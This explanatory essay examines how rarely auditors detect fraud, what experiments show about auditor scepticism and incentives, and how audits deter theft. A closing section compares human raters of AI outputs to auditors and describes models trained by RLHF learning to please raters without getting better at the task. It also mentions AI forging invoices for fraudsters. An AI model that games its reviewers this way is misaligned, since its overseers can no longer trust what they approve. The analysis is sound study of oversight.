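Other methods estimate at least as much fraud. Dyck and colleagues list a survey in which finance chiefs estimated that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, an accounting model that flagged 18% of companies a year as manipulators, and a model of newly listed companies that implied 10% to 15%. These measures are not quite equivalent, since managing earnings can be legal. The estimates furthest from the Andersen study's come from Zakolyukina's 2018 model of how chief executives weigh the gains from manipulation against the risk of discovery. It implies that 73% of them manipulate their accounts and that the detection likelihood is only 0.06. Her measure is closest to restatements, for which the Andersen study gives a likelihood of 0.34, more than five times as high.

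The Andersen data are more than twenty years old. They end just as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was changing how companies and auditors worked, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the law reduced fraud. The accounting model and the model of newly listed companies both use data that stop in 2005. More recently, respondents to ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies 2025 Benchmarking Report* (2025) estimated that a typical American public company loses 2.5% of revenue to fraud each year, including undetected fraud. But this figure is based on opinion, some of it about companies the respondents had never seen from the inside, and it covers the amount lost, so it doesn't show how likely a fraud is to be detected.

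### The part that auditors find

The 0.33 is the chance that anyone exposes a fraud, including employees, journalists and the company itself, so the chance that auditors do is smaller. In the same researchers' earlier study of lawsuits, auditors exposed 7.4% of the frauds. If the frauds in that study were a third of all those that large companies committed, auditors exposed about 2.5% of the total. The later study also credits auditors when a qualified opinion led someone else to reveal the fraud. By that count, they detected at least 44 of the frauds in the sample, or about 20% of those exposed and 7% of all those committed.

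Both figures include frauds like the one at Sotheby's, where the accounts broke no rule. These made up 35% of the total. If auditors exposed none of them, they exposed about 4% of the rest on the strict count and 10% on the generous one. Those are the chances over a fraud's whole life. The exposed securities frauds lasted about two years on average, long enough for two audits, which suggests a chance of roughly 2% to 5% per audit. The chance per audit is lower if hidden frauds last longer than exposed ones.

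The same adjustment lowers the rate in the illustration based on ACFE's survey, where auditors found 24 of the 100 eligible frauds that came to light. If another 200 stayed hidden, auditors found 24 of 300, or 8%. The two results are close, but that is weak support for either, because it was a guess that a tenth of frauds were eligible, and the Andersen study covers only large listed companies.

Auditors may have improved since then. After 2002, they exposed 24% of the frauds that were revealed by someone outside the company, though that figure rests on very few cases. If that share lasted, and companies went on revealing as many frauds themselves as before, the 2.5% would rise to nearly 6%.

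## Whether auditors cannot see fraud or do not look for it

If a single audit has something like a 2% to 5% chance of exposing a fraud at a large company, auditors can say the fraud was well hidden, and their critics can say they didn't look hard enough. Real audits rarely settle the argument, because nobody knows how many clues were there to find. In an experiment, the researcher knows which accounts are false and can give every auditor the same evidence, then change the instructions, time or pay to see whether more of them find the fraud.

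### Missing fraud that the evidence reveals

Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001), in *Detecting Deception*, asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases each. The cases described real companies that had committed financial fraud, though the partners didn't know that. Many partners missed the manipulations, but a few found them consistently.

Every partner had the same papers, so concealment can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. Practice at catching fraudsters probably can't either, because a partner meets few frauds in a career. The researchers think the successful partners used a habit from everyday life, where people learn to spot deception by asking what the other person wants. When auditors with this habit find an inconsistency, they ask what the managers were trying to achieve and how they could have done it.

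An auditor at Calder Pumps who asks why the gross margin rose will hear that prices went up. Asking how a finance director would inflate profit by $4 million might instead lead the auditor to check large sales to unfamiliar customers and find the fake ones to Northgate Supply.

The researchers wrote a computer model that reasons this way, and it detected the frauds in the cases. They then put errors into its accounting knowledge to imitate each partner's mistakes, and the altered versions matched 84 of the 96 results. That match is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers based the errors on those same mistakes. In addition, all four companies had committed fraud, so a partner who suspected everybody would have scored as well as a discerning one.

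A later dissertation by Simon, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* (2008), tested whether auditors can adopt the habit when prompted. Simon prompted some auditors to link warning signs and odd figures to the managers' goals, and they identified more of the relevant fraud risks than auditors without the prompt. Prompting auditors takes almost no effort, though identifying a risk is still some way short of finding a fraud.

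Auditors also have to judge what managers tell them. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2017), Hobson, Mayew and colleagues recruited 31 current or retired auditors, most of them partners, with an average of 24 years' experience. Each auditor judged excerpts of about seven minutes from four earnings calls, the public telephone meetings in which executives discuss results with analysts. The researchers drew the calls from ten companies, five of which later corrected the results in circumstances that suggested fraud, and told the auditors that half of the ten were fraudulent.

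Half of the auditors were also told that people tend to feel uncomfortable when they say something they know is untrue, but not which words or tones reveal that discomfort.

| | Fraudulent companies judged correctly | Other companies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors without the advice | 43% | 83% |
| Auditors with the advice | 70% | 72% |

Without the advice, the auditors did no better than chance on the fraudulent companies. They suspected only 31% of the companies they heard, although they knew that about half were likely to be fraudulent. Hobson and colleagues attribute this to auditors learning over their careers that a false accusation does them serious harm, while a missed fraud usually does them none. The auditors in the experiment had no client to lose or budget to overrun, so if this explanation is right, their caution had become a habit.

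Auditors also marked the passages that worried them, and the advice made them more suspicious of the fraud in particular, not of everything. Those who received it marked 32% of the sentences that concerned the fraud, against 21% for the others, while both groups marked about 15% of the remaining sentences. Even the auditors with the advice left unmarked about two-thirds of what the executives said about the fraud.

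The improvement from 43% to 70% comes from about 30 judgements in each group, so around eight judgements account for it. The choice of calls also helped, because the researchers picked eight of the ten for the wide gap in vocal discomfort that software had measured between fraudulent and other companies. This made the clue in the advice unusually reliable. Audit students who had done internships did no better than chance on the fraudulent companies with or without the advice (47% and 50%). Training also did not help senior accountants spot lies in an earlier test by Lee and Welker, which used simulated interviews with business students playing the client.

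Fraud is also much rarer in practice than in the experiment. If 100 of 1,000 large companies were committing fraud, roughly the proportion that Dyck and colleagues estimated, auditors without the advice would catch 43 and wrongly suspect 153 of the honest 900. Auditors with it would catch 70 and wrongly suspect 252. In both cases, only about 22% of the suspicions would be correct. The rise in false alarms may be chance, because the gap between 83% and 72% was not statistically reliable. If it is real, finding 27 more frauds would mean paying to investigate 99 more innocent companies.

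### Testing more without testing the right thing

An auditor who recognises a risk still has to choose a test that would expose the fraud. Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous studied how audit seniors, who plan and supervise much of the daily work, adapt a standard audit programme when the risk of fraud is high (*How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?*, 2011). The materials contained clues to a particular kind of fraud. Hammersley and colleagues varied what they told the seniors about a material weakness, a flaw in the company's controls serious enough to let a material misstatement through.

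The better-informed seniors wrote worse programmes, according to Emory Business' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012), a summary from the university where Kadous teaches. The changes they proposed tended to be inefficient and would not have been effective at detecting the fraud. Programmes improved as seniors identified more risk factors specific to that fraud, so a general warning seems to help much less than a theory of what the managers might be doing.

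At Calder, a senior with a general worry about revenue might raise the sample from 60 invoices to 120. If Northgate has signed a genuine order and accepted genuine pumps, the team will learn nothing from the extra 60. A senior who suspects secret rights of return would look at what customers sent back in January. The experiment tested seniors working alone. On a real audit, a good manager or partner would correct some of their plans.

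Managers can also exploit the audit plan. Under a risk-based approach, auditors spend most of their time on the accounts most likely to be wrong. This suits honest mistakes, because where they occur doesn't depend on where auditors look. In *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk*, Bowlin (2011) had participants play a simplified game as auditors or managers. The auditors concentrated on the accounts that were riskiest before anyone tried to cheat. The managers noticed and falsified the supposedly low-risk accounts more often.

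Bowlin then prompted some of the auditors to predict what the managers expected them to do and how the managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts, whether their budget was generous or tight. Bowlin's dissertation, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, reports that larger budgets led auditors to do more work overall, but it was the prompted auditors who put almost all of their additional effort into the low-risk accounts.

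In a made-up example, Calder's auditor has 100 hours to divide between sales and prepaid insurance, and each hour adds half a percentage point to the chance of exposing a fake entry in that account. A risk-based plan that gives sales 90 hours and insurance 10 has a 45% chance of exposing a fake entry in sales but only a 5% chance in insurance, so a finance director who guesses the plan will put his fake entry in insurance.

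Doubling the hours in the same proportions raises his risk of being caught from 5% to 10%. Splitting the original 100 hours evenly raises it to 25%. But with the even split, a sales manager who books January's orders in December to earn a bonus would face a 25% risk rather than 45%. Auditors cannot be sure which kind of person they face, which is one reason an international rule requires them to vary their tests unpredictably.

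Bowlin's game is very different from a real audit, because its accounts are abstract and its players can't forge invoices or lie in person. But it isolates a failure that the profession's argument about concealment leaves out. Fraud in the low-risk account succeeds without forged documents because nobody examines that account.

How managers talk may also affect the audit plan. Management-Issues' *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes* describes an experiment in which Jennifer Joe and her colleagues asked 67 senior auditors to audit an imaginary company that was either high-risk or low-risk. Some auditors read statements in which the manager was "absolutely certain", and others read more tentative ones. The manager's confidence influenced the depth and quality of the audit at the high-risk company, where auditors should have given it the least weight.

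More recent work suggests that smarter auditing also changes what fraudsters do. The University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand* (2025) summarises an experiment in which managers who heard that their auditors anticipate manipulation were less likely to commit fraud than managers who heard that their auditors follow standard procedures. But those who still committed fraud put more effort into hiding it, which made it harder to detect. An audit firm that improved in this way might therefore find fewer frauds, and its detection share could fall.

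### The price of looking and finding nothing

Suppose a junior auditor notices something odd, spends extra hours on it and finds an innocent explanation. She has done what the standards require. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested how her supervisor would judge her.

Researchers asked 96 audit seniors at one international firm to evaluate Sam, a fictional staff member auditing an invented manufacturer. Sam finds that the revenue of the sporting goods division doesn't fit other evidence. He investigates, goes well over his time budget and traces the discrepancy to work that the division has moved overseas. In one version of the story, the revenue is correct. In the other, the overseas operation has been booking revenue too early, and Sam has found a significant misstatement. In both versions, he sees the same evidence and takes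 the same steps.

*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with 89 seniors from two of the eight largest firms, who had more experience evaluating staff. The seniors marked Sam from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations), and the average marks hardly differed between the two studies.

| | Sam finds no misstatement | Sam finds a misstatement |
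|---|---|---|
| 2016 study | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| 2019 study | 1.65 | 3.26 |

The researchers say that supervisors "penalize" fruitless scepticism. Sam's 1.65 is still better than "met expectations", but he loses about half his mark because of something he couldn't have known when he decided to investigate.

Sam's next decision depends on how that compares with ignoring the discrepancy, which neither table entry measures. If ignoring it and finishing on time would have scored 2.5, investigating would improve his expected score only when the chance of a misstatement exceeded about 53%. Most odd figures have innocent explanations, so he would ignore them if he wanted the best rating. If ignoring the discrepancy would have scored 1.5, investigating would always be better for his expected score. The experiment shows that supervisors reward luck, but not how much this discourages staff from looking.

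The 2016 study tested two possible remedies, closer consultation between Sam and his supervisor and stronger support for the audit team from the company's audit committee, but neither made much difference. The International Federation of Accountants' *Research insights auditor professional skepticism part I incentives and time* reports that the effect was present even when the supervisor had approved the extra work. In 2019, Brazel and colleagues added a note to the budget file explaining why Sam had needed the extra hours. Supervisors then tended to see the overrun as a normal cost of the audit rather than lost time, but they did not give Sam a better mark.

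Rewarding people for appropriate suspicion whatever they find can also backfire. NC State University's *Encouraging skepticism in auditors* (2021) describes three experiments by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, from their study *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism? It Depends*. They found that a reward for fruitless scepticism could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks, even when those tasks contained warning signs. The auditors hadn't expected the reward, so they treated it as a gain and became cautious about risking it. Another investigation might take more hours and again find nothing, so the safe choice was not to investigate. If that explanation is right, the problem is that the reward was a surprise, and a firm that rewarded such work routinely might get a better result.

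Hobson and colleagues also cite one study that found auditors become more reluctant to be sceptical as they gain experience, and another that found junior staff collect less evidence to avoid awkward meetings with a client's managers. The law does little to offset this reluctance, because the whistleblower rewards in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, generally exclude a company's auditors.

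### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The critics' more serious charge is that audit firms avoid finding fraud because they want to keep the client. A US Senate investigative committee accused KPMG of "willful blindness" for dismissing warning signs at Silicon Valley Bank and two other regional lenders, which failed after receiving clean audit reports. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* reports that the committee blamed incentives to overlook problems to keep clients. The committee knew that the banks had failed, just as Sam's supervisors knew what he had found, so its judgement may suffer from the same bias. The failures also don't show that KPMG missed fraud, because a bank can fail without any.

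A field experiment in India provides much better evidence about payment, although it concerned pollution rather than accounts. In Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied all 473 plants subject to this rule in two industrial regions.

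They left about half of the plants under the old system as a control group. For the others, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements.
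- From the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also checked a sample of the control plants. Auditors there had reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than implausibly low ones. Some auditors probably took no measurements, since plants could buy a report for $200 to $300, less than it cost to do the work.

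Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading falsely, which would bring the rate of false passes from 29% down to about 6%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

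Every plant in the new system got the random assignment, the central payment, the checks and the bonus, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped by itself. A reformer who adopted only one element, such as paying auditors from a common fund, would have no experimental result to rely on.

For financial audits, the study is evidence against relying on professional duty alone to keep auditors honest when the client chooses and pays them. Gujarat already had rules similar to some common proposals. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, yet false passes were common. In the United States, three former SEC chairmen argued for compulsory rotation of auditors while Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley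 Act, but Congress did not adopt it. The Indian result suggests that rotation alone might not have worked as they hoped, although Gujarat also had little enforcement.

The size of the effect does not carry over to American audit firms, which face inspections, lawsuits and independent audit committees and so probably have less room to improve than auditors who invented their readings. The Gujarat auditors could also find the truth with an instrument, and the main problem was that they didn't want to report it. Calder's auditor may want the truth and still receive a false confirmation from Northgate, a situation the experiment did not test.

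The checks would also be difficult to copy. An engineer can sample the same chimney a fortnight later and compare the correct reading with the auditor's, but a second accounting firm that wrote to Northgate would get the same lie. Paying for accuracy is harder still when fraud is rare. If 10% of companies commit fraud, an auditor who gives every company a clean opinion will be right about 90% of them, and many of the errors will never come to light. In Gujarat, violations were so common that an auditor who passed everybody would soon have stood out.

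### Software and AI-generated forgeries

Software could in principle help with both problems, since it has no client to lose and can check every entry in a ledger. Its record on spotting deception is modest so far. In 2012 studies that Hobson and colleagues cite, programs that analysed earnings calls classified companies correctly 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the experienced auditors without the advice. Those programs long predate today's AI models, which may be much better.

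Even a very good detector would leave auditors with many false alerts to check. Marden Foods had 100,000 supplier invoices, of which 50 were fake. A program that caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine invoices would flag 45 fakes and 9,995 genuine invoices, or about 220 false alerts for each fake. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, there would still be about 22 false alerts for each fake, and a junior auditor who followed them up would spend most of the time in Sam's position, over budget and having found nothing.

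The American Accounting Association's *Recent Research on the Identification, Assessment, and Response to Fraud Risks* summarises a review of studies from 2017 to 2023. The review found that technology that structures a team's discussion of fraud risks can reduce the team's performance, while leadership by the audit partner and good collaboration help. It also stresses cues from outside the company, such as industry benchmarks. That makes sense, because a finance director can alter Calder's figures but not those of its competitors.

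AI can also help fraudsters. Forging a convincing invoice once took some skill, and auditors look for mistakes that people make when forging by hand, such as a repeated serial number or an unfamiliar logo. An image generator can make hundreds of different invoices that look right.

An auditor's chance of discovering fraud depends on how often they recognise a fake. Marden's auditor, who checked 60 risky invoices and could recognise one fake in five, had about a 21% chance of discovering the fraud. If better forgeries cut the recognition rate to one in twenty, the chance falls to about 6%, and the auditor would need to check about 240 invoices to get back to 21%. If the fakes are perfect, checking more invoices does not help.

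AI could also replace an accomplice. Calder's finance director needed Northgate's owner to answer the auditor's letter, and the owner might have talked. If Northgate had been fictitious, with a website and a language model to answer its emails, there would have been no owner to talk. But AI doesn't put pumps in a warehouse or money in a bank account, so a stock count or a look at the bank's own secure website remains about as reliable as before. AI weakens the tests that rely on documents and correspondence, so reading more documents is the wrong response to better forgeries.

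### Which failures more effort would cure

More hours would prevent the clearest failures, where an auditor skipped a test that would have caught the fraud, as BDO's Brazilian firm did with its journal-entry tests. But preventing all of these would probably raise the auditors' share of detected frauds only from about 2% to 3%.

Extra hours would help much less if auditors are working from the wrong plan. The seniors in the experiment by Hammersley and colleagues had more information and used it badly, and Bowlin found that auditors neglected the low-risk accounts unless something made them think about the manager. A short prompt may help more here than a bigger budget. The veterans who listened to the earnings calls also did better after a few lines of advice. These are all laboratory results, though, and a prompt that works once may lose its effect when auditors read it on every job.

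The experiments can't measure how much concealment limits auditors. To test whether auditors notice a clue, a researcher has to leave one in the materials, and the partners who consistently found the frauds in the four cases showed that the clues were there. Real frauds may leave fewer clues. In the Northgate scheme, a larger sample of Calder's invoices would show nothing wrong, so more effort would help only if the team investigated the customer.

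Auditors also need a motive to look hard for fraud. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, auditors had strong reason to scrutinize its former clients, and they exposed fraud there at about three times the usual rate, though the cases were few. If a strong motive and a fresh look really did triple the chance that an audit exposes a fraud, from 2–5% to 6–15%, a typical audit would still miss a fraud at least 85% of the time.

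## How much fraud audits prevent or correct

Auditors can stop a fraud without exposing it. They may make a company correct a false figure before it publishes its accounts, and the prospect of an audit may deter some people from committing fraud. Lists of known frauds leave out both effects. If auditors do most of their good in these ways, a detection share of 2% is a poor measure of how useful they are.

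Auditors correct many misstatements, but nobody knows how many of these are deliberate. There is good evidence that audits deter theft, but it comes from audits of public spending, not of company accounts.

### Corrections before publication

An audit adjustment is a change to the draft accounts that the auditor proposes after finding a misstatement. The managers either record the change or waive it, leaving the figure as it was. The auditor can accept a waiver if the uncorrected misstatements are immaterial. At Calder Pumps, the finance director recorded the write-down on the old pumps and waived the estimated overstatement of sales.

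Audit adjustments are common. *The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment*, a study of one Big Four firm's working papers, found 458 proposed adjustments in 163 audits during 2002. Clients waived about 24% of them and recorded the rest, slightly more than two per audit. Because 2002 followed several financial scandals, auditors and clients may have been more careful than usual.

Most of these adjustments probably fixed mistakes or settled differences of opinion, such as over the value of old stock. But suppose Calder's finance director knew that the old pumps would never sell, and kept them on the books at full value to protect his bonus. When the auditor objects, he says he overlooked them and agrees to the write-down. The audit file then shows an ordinary adjustment, and the auditor may never suspect that the director overvalued the pumps on purpose.

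The false figure never reaches investors, so they have nothing to sue over, Calder has nothing to restate and the SEC has no misleading accounts to act on. No fraud examiner will investigate unless someone at Calder becomes suspicious. The attempt therefore doesn't appear in ACFE's survey, the lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues studied or their comparison of Arthur Andersen's former clients.

Counting the missing cases could raise the auditors' share substantially. Suppose one recorded adjustment in 100 (an invented figure) corrects a deliberate misstatement, which would be about two for every 100 audits. On the earlier estimates, roughly 10% of large companies commit fraud and an audit has a 2% to 5% chance of exposing it, so auditors expose 0.2 to 0.5 frauds per 100 audits. Silent corrections would then outnumber exposures by between four and ten to one. Adding them to the lawsuit sample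 in that proportion would raise the auditors' share from 7.4% to between 29% and 47%. However, most of the corrected misstatements would be far smaller than the frauds behind those lawsuits.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2016), in *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality*, examined how audit adjustments changed Chinese companies' accruals, the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as an unpaid invoice. Managers who want to inflate profit often use accruals because cash is harder to fake. The adjustments lowered accruals overall, as one would expect if managers tend to overstate profit and auditors correct the overstatement.

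However, the adjustments lowered accruals by more than they lowered the absolute size of accruals. If an auditor cuts a company's accruals from $5 million to $4 million, both measures fall by $1 million. If the auditor cuts them from −$5 million to −$6 million, accruals fall but their absolute size grows. So auditors probably also cut profits at some companies whose accounts were already cautious, which looks more like a general preference for caution than the discovery of a deception.

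Lennox and colleagues also looked at the unusually large number of companies that report profits just above zero, which many researchers read as a sign that managers turn small losses into small profits. The adjustments did not reduce the number of these companies. If the researchers are right, auditors let through manipulation that is almost certainly deliberate, perhaps because the amounts are too small for their tests.

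Some misstatements that auditors find still reach investors uncorrected. *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2022) studies these waived adjustments in a large sample of audits that the PCAOB had inspected. Waivers were associated with a motive to meet or beat an earnings target, and with material misstatements in the accounts. Auditors responded the following year by working harder, charging more and proposing more adjustments, but the company had already published the uncorrected figures. These are correlations, and a careless company might both waive more adjustments and misstate more.

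The best evidence that audit adjustments keep false figures out of published accounts comes from a Chinese rule that seems to have reduced those adjustments. China phased in compulsory audits of companies' internal controls, and auditors had to disclose any weaknesses publicly. Lennox and Wu (2022), in *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality*, argue that this increased conflict between auditors and their clients, which made auditors less likely to detect misstatements in the draft accounts. Adjustments fell after the rule took effect, and the fall was associated with more material misstatements. The result doesn't separate deliberate misstatements from mistakes, but it suggests that giving auditors an extra duty can make an audit worse if managers respond by telling them less.

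### Victims with and without an audit

The simplest way to look for deterrence is to compare organisations that have audits with those that don't. In its 2026 survey, ACFE made this kind of comparison for all 18 precautions it asked about, and six of them appear below.

| Precaution | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
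| External audit of the accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 15 months |
| Internal audit department | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

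Losses were a third lower in organisations with an external audit, but they were half as large in organisations with a code of conduct, which involves no checking. Careful organisations probably adopt many controls together, so the comparison credits each control with the effect of the others. ACFE states that the presence of a control reduced losses by 37% on average. If each of the 18 controls did that independently, having all of them would reduce a $150,000 loss to less than $40.

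The audits found only about 2% of the frauds, so detection alone can't explain why the typical fraud was three months shorter at audited organisations. Size alone can't explain the gap in losses either, because the median loss without an audit was $150,000, while the highest median for any size of organisation was $126,000. The remaining possible explanations are deterrence, other precautions and other differences between the organisations, and the survey can't separate their effects.

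A bigger problem is that the survey covered only organisations that had suffered fraud. If audits prevented half of all frauds, 100 of 1,000 audited companies might suffer one, compared with 200 of 1,000 unaudited companies. If audits deterred large and small frauds equally, the median loss among victims would be the same in both groups, and the comparison would show no benefit. If they mostly deterred small frauds, the median loss would be higher at the audited companies, and audits would look harmful.

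### Village roads in Indonesia

Measuring deterrence requires knowing how much people stole, including thefts nobody caught. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 of public money for its project. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose which villages would learn, before building began, that the agency was certain to audit them.

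After the villages had built their roads, engineers dug ten holes in each road to measure how much material it contained. The team also collected local prices and asked villagers what wages the project had paid, then used this information to estimate what each road had cost. The missing money was the difference between this estimate and what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows away, so the team built four short test roads where nobody stole anything and used the losses there to correct the estimate.

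In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain of an audit. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. It was 9.1 percentage points when Olken included culverts and other small works, but only 4.8 points in one analysis of the roads alone, a gap that could be due to chance. Olken summarizes the effect as about eight points, or roughly 30% of the missing money.

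Officials stole less because they expected an audit, not because the auditors corrected anything. The auditors visited some villages during construction and the others only after the engineers had measured the roads, and Olken found no reliable difference between the two groups.

This matters for interpreting the low detection share because the auditors were not good at proving theft. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but usually a procedural one, such as a missing receipt or a purchase without written bids. Someone who counted only proven thefts would have concluded that the audits achieved very little.

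Officials probably worried more about the public meeting where the auditors read out their findings than about prosecution, which was rare. The audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending would go missing in those villages if they expected an audit.

Even so, about a fifth of the money went missing in the villages that were certain of an audit. Officials there also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. The auditors did not check who worked on the road, so hiring relatives may have been another way to profit, although relatives may have been more reliable workers.

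Olken also tested whether giving villagers more chances to report problems would reduce the missing spending. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. Neither made a reliable difference on average. In this experiment, audits prevented more theft than reports from villagers did, although tips expose far more frauds than external audits in ACFE's survey.

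One explanation is that people leave the monitoring to the auditors. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without an audit and no effect in villages with one. If employees react similarly, a company's audit could lead them to submit fewer tips, which would offset part of its benefit.

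### Audits by lottery in Brazil

The Indonesian audits happened once, whereas *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) covers a Brazilian programme that ran for years. In 2003, the federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by public lottery, so mayors could not predict the audits. It sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to check how each municipality had spent federal money. By February 2015, it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

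The lottery let researchers compare municipalities on their first audit with others it had picked before. Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the municipalities with a past audit. The whole programme may have prevented more than that, because municipalities on their first audit also knew the lottery might pick them and may have been deterred too.

A mayor's chance of an audit during one term ranged from about 9% to 26%, depending on the state, but mayors could not know how many audit lotteries there would be. Avis and colleagues think being audited led mayors to take the risk seriously. Municipalities with local media to spread the news also had about 7.5% less corruption for each additional neighbour audited. In the researchers' model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the reduction in corruption. Municipalities with a past audit were 20% more likely to face legal action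 later.

The study's weakness is that its measure of corruption came from the auditors. Mayors who had already been audited might have learned to hide theft better, in which case the auditors would have found less of it even if it hadn't fallen. The researchers tested for this and found no evidence of it, but they had no independent measure like the holes Olken used to check the roads. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, are also less optimistic about the same audits. They studied officials below the mayor and found a short-run improvement only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

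### Why a company's yearly audit may deter less

Calder's managers know that the auditors will come every year, roughly when, and how large a misstatement has to be before it matters. The Indonesian audits were certain and announced too, so audits can deter people without being a surprise. But those audits were new to the villages, so the officials had no earlier audit to learn from. A storeman at Calder who has stolen pumps through three yearly audits knows what the auditors failed to notice.

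The effect of a check that people can see coming seems to wear off. Avis and colleagues contrast their results with a study of Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced municipal corruption, but the improvement disappeared in later rounds.

Auditors behave in a similar way when someone checks their work. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that partners at the largest American firms could predict which of their audits the firm would inspect, and that their teams concentrated their effort on those audits. *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, a study of the regulator's inspections, found that auditor effort and the quality of the client's accounts declined after an inspection with no serious finding, which suggests that people relax after passing a check.

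Company auditors also have a narrower task. The Indonesian auditors inspected a single small project for misuse of money and told the whole village what they found. Calder's auditors look for misstatements of about $1 million, and the public sees little of their work beyond the opinion. Calder chooses and pays its auditor, which is the arrangement that led to so many false reports in the Indian pollution experiment.

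Some of these differences might not matter much, because deterrence depends on what people believe about audits. A clerk who has never heard of materiality may think auditors check every payment, and so decide not to steal $20,000, even though the auditors would almost certainly have missed it. The expectation gap may therefore prevent some thefts.

Nobody seems to have directly measured whether companies with audits commit less fraud than companies without them. One obstacle is that most countries require audits of all listed companies, which leaves no unaudited group for comparison. The nearest result is from the laboratory experiment that the University of Alabama described, but it compared managers who faced one kind of auditor with managers who faced another.

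### Measuring the effect

Researchers could estimate how often auditors correct deliberate misstatements by starting with the proposed adjustments recorded in audit files. Independent readers could judge how likely each misstatement was to be deliberate, for example by asking whether it lifted profit over a target or whether the same error came back every year. They could also consider whether the company had a motive. Lennox, Wang and Wu (2018), in *Earnings management, audit adjustments, and the financing of corporate acquisitions*, studied companies that were about to buy another company with their own shares, and so had a reason to inflate profit beforehand. Readers would still misjudge some cases, but even a rough estimate would be better than the invented figure of one in 100.

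Deterrence is harder to measure. Some countries exempt small companies from audit, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below the size limit. That would show little about large companies, where the biggest financial statement frauds occur.

A regulator could copy the Indonesian experiment with listed companies by adding a forensic examination to the usual audit instead of removing the audit. It would warn a random half of the companies that a forensic team will examine next year's accounts, then send the same kind of team to the other half without warning. Both halves need examining because forensic teams sent only to the warned companies would expose more fraud there, even if the warning had reduced it.

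Such an experiment would have to be large. If 10% of the unwarned companies committed fraud and the warning cut this to 7%, about the same proportional reduction as in Indonesia, the regulator would need about 1,350 companies in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That assumes the forensic teams find every fraud, and if they found only a third, the regulator would need about 4,300 in each half. Even the smaller version would take about 2,700 forensic examinations, nearly the number of large American companies in the Andersen study.

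## The case that people who rate AI outputs face the same limits

Like an auditor, a person who rates an AI model's answers has limited time to check work that somebody else prepared. Training also pushes the model towards whatever raters approve, so it can get better at passing review without getting better at the task. Researchers have produced this effect in small experiments, but the best-known one had serious defects, and the evidence about stronger models is mixed.

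### How ratings train a model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The model starts by imitating a set of ideal answers. It then writes its own answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

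Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers usually collect a smaller set of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then does most of the scoring. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model learns the raters' weaknesses along with their judgement. If raters tend to approve any answer that quotes a statistic, the reward model will give high scores to answers with statistics, whether or not the numbers are real.

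### What auditors and raters have in common

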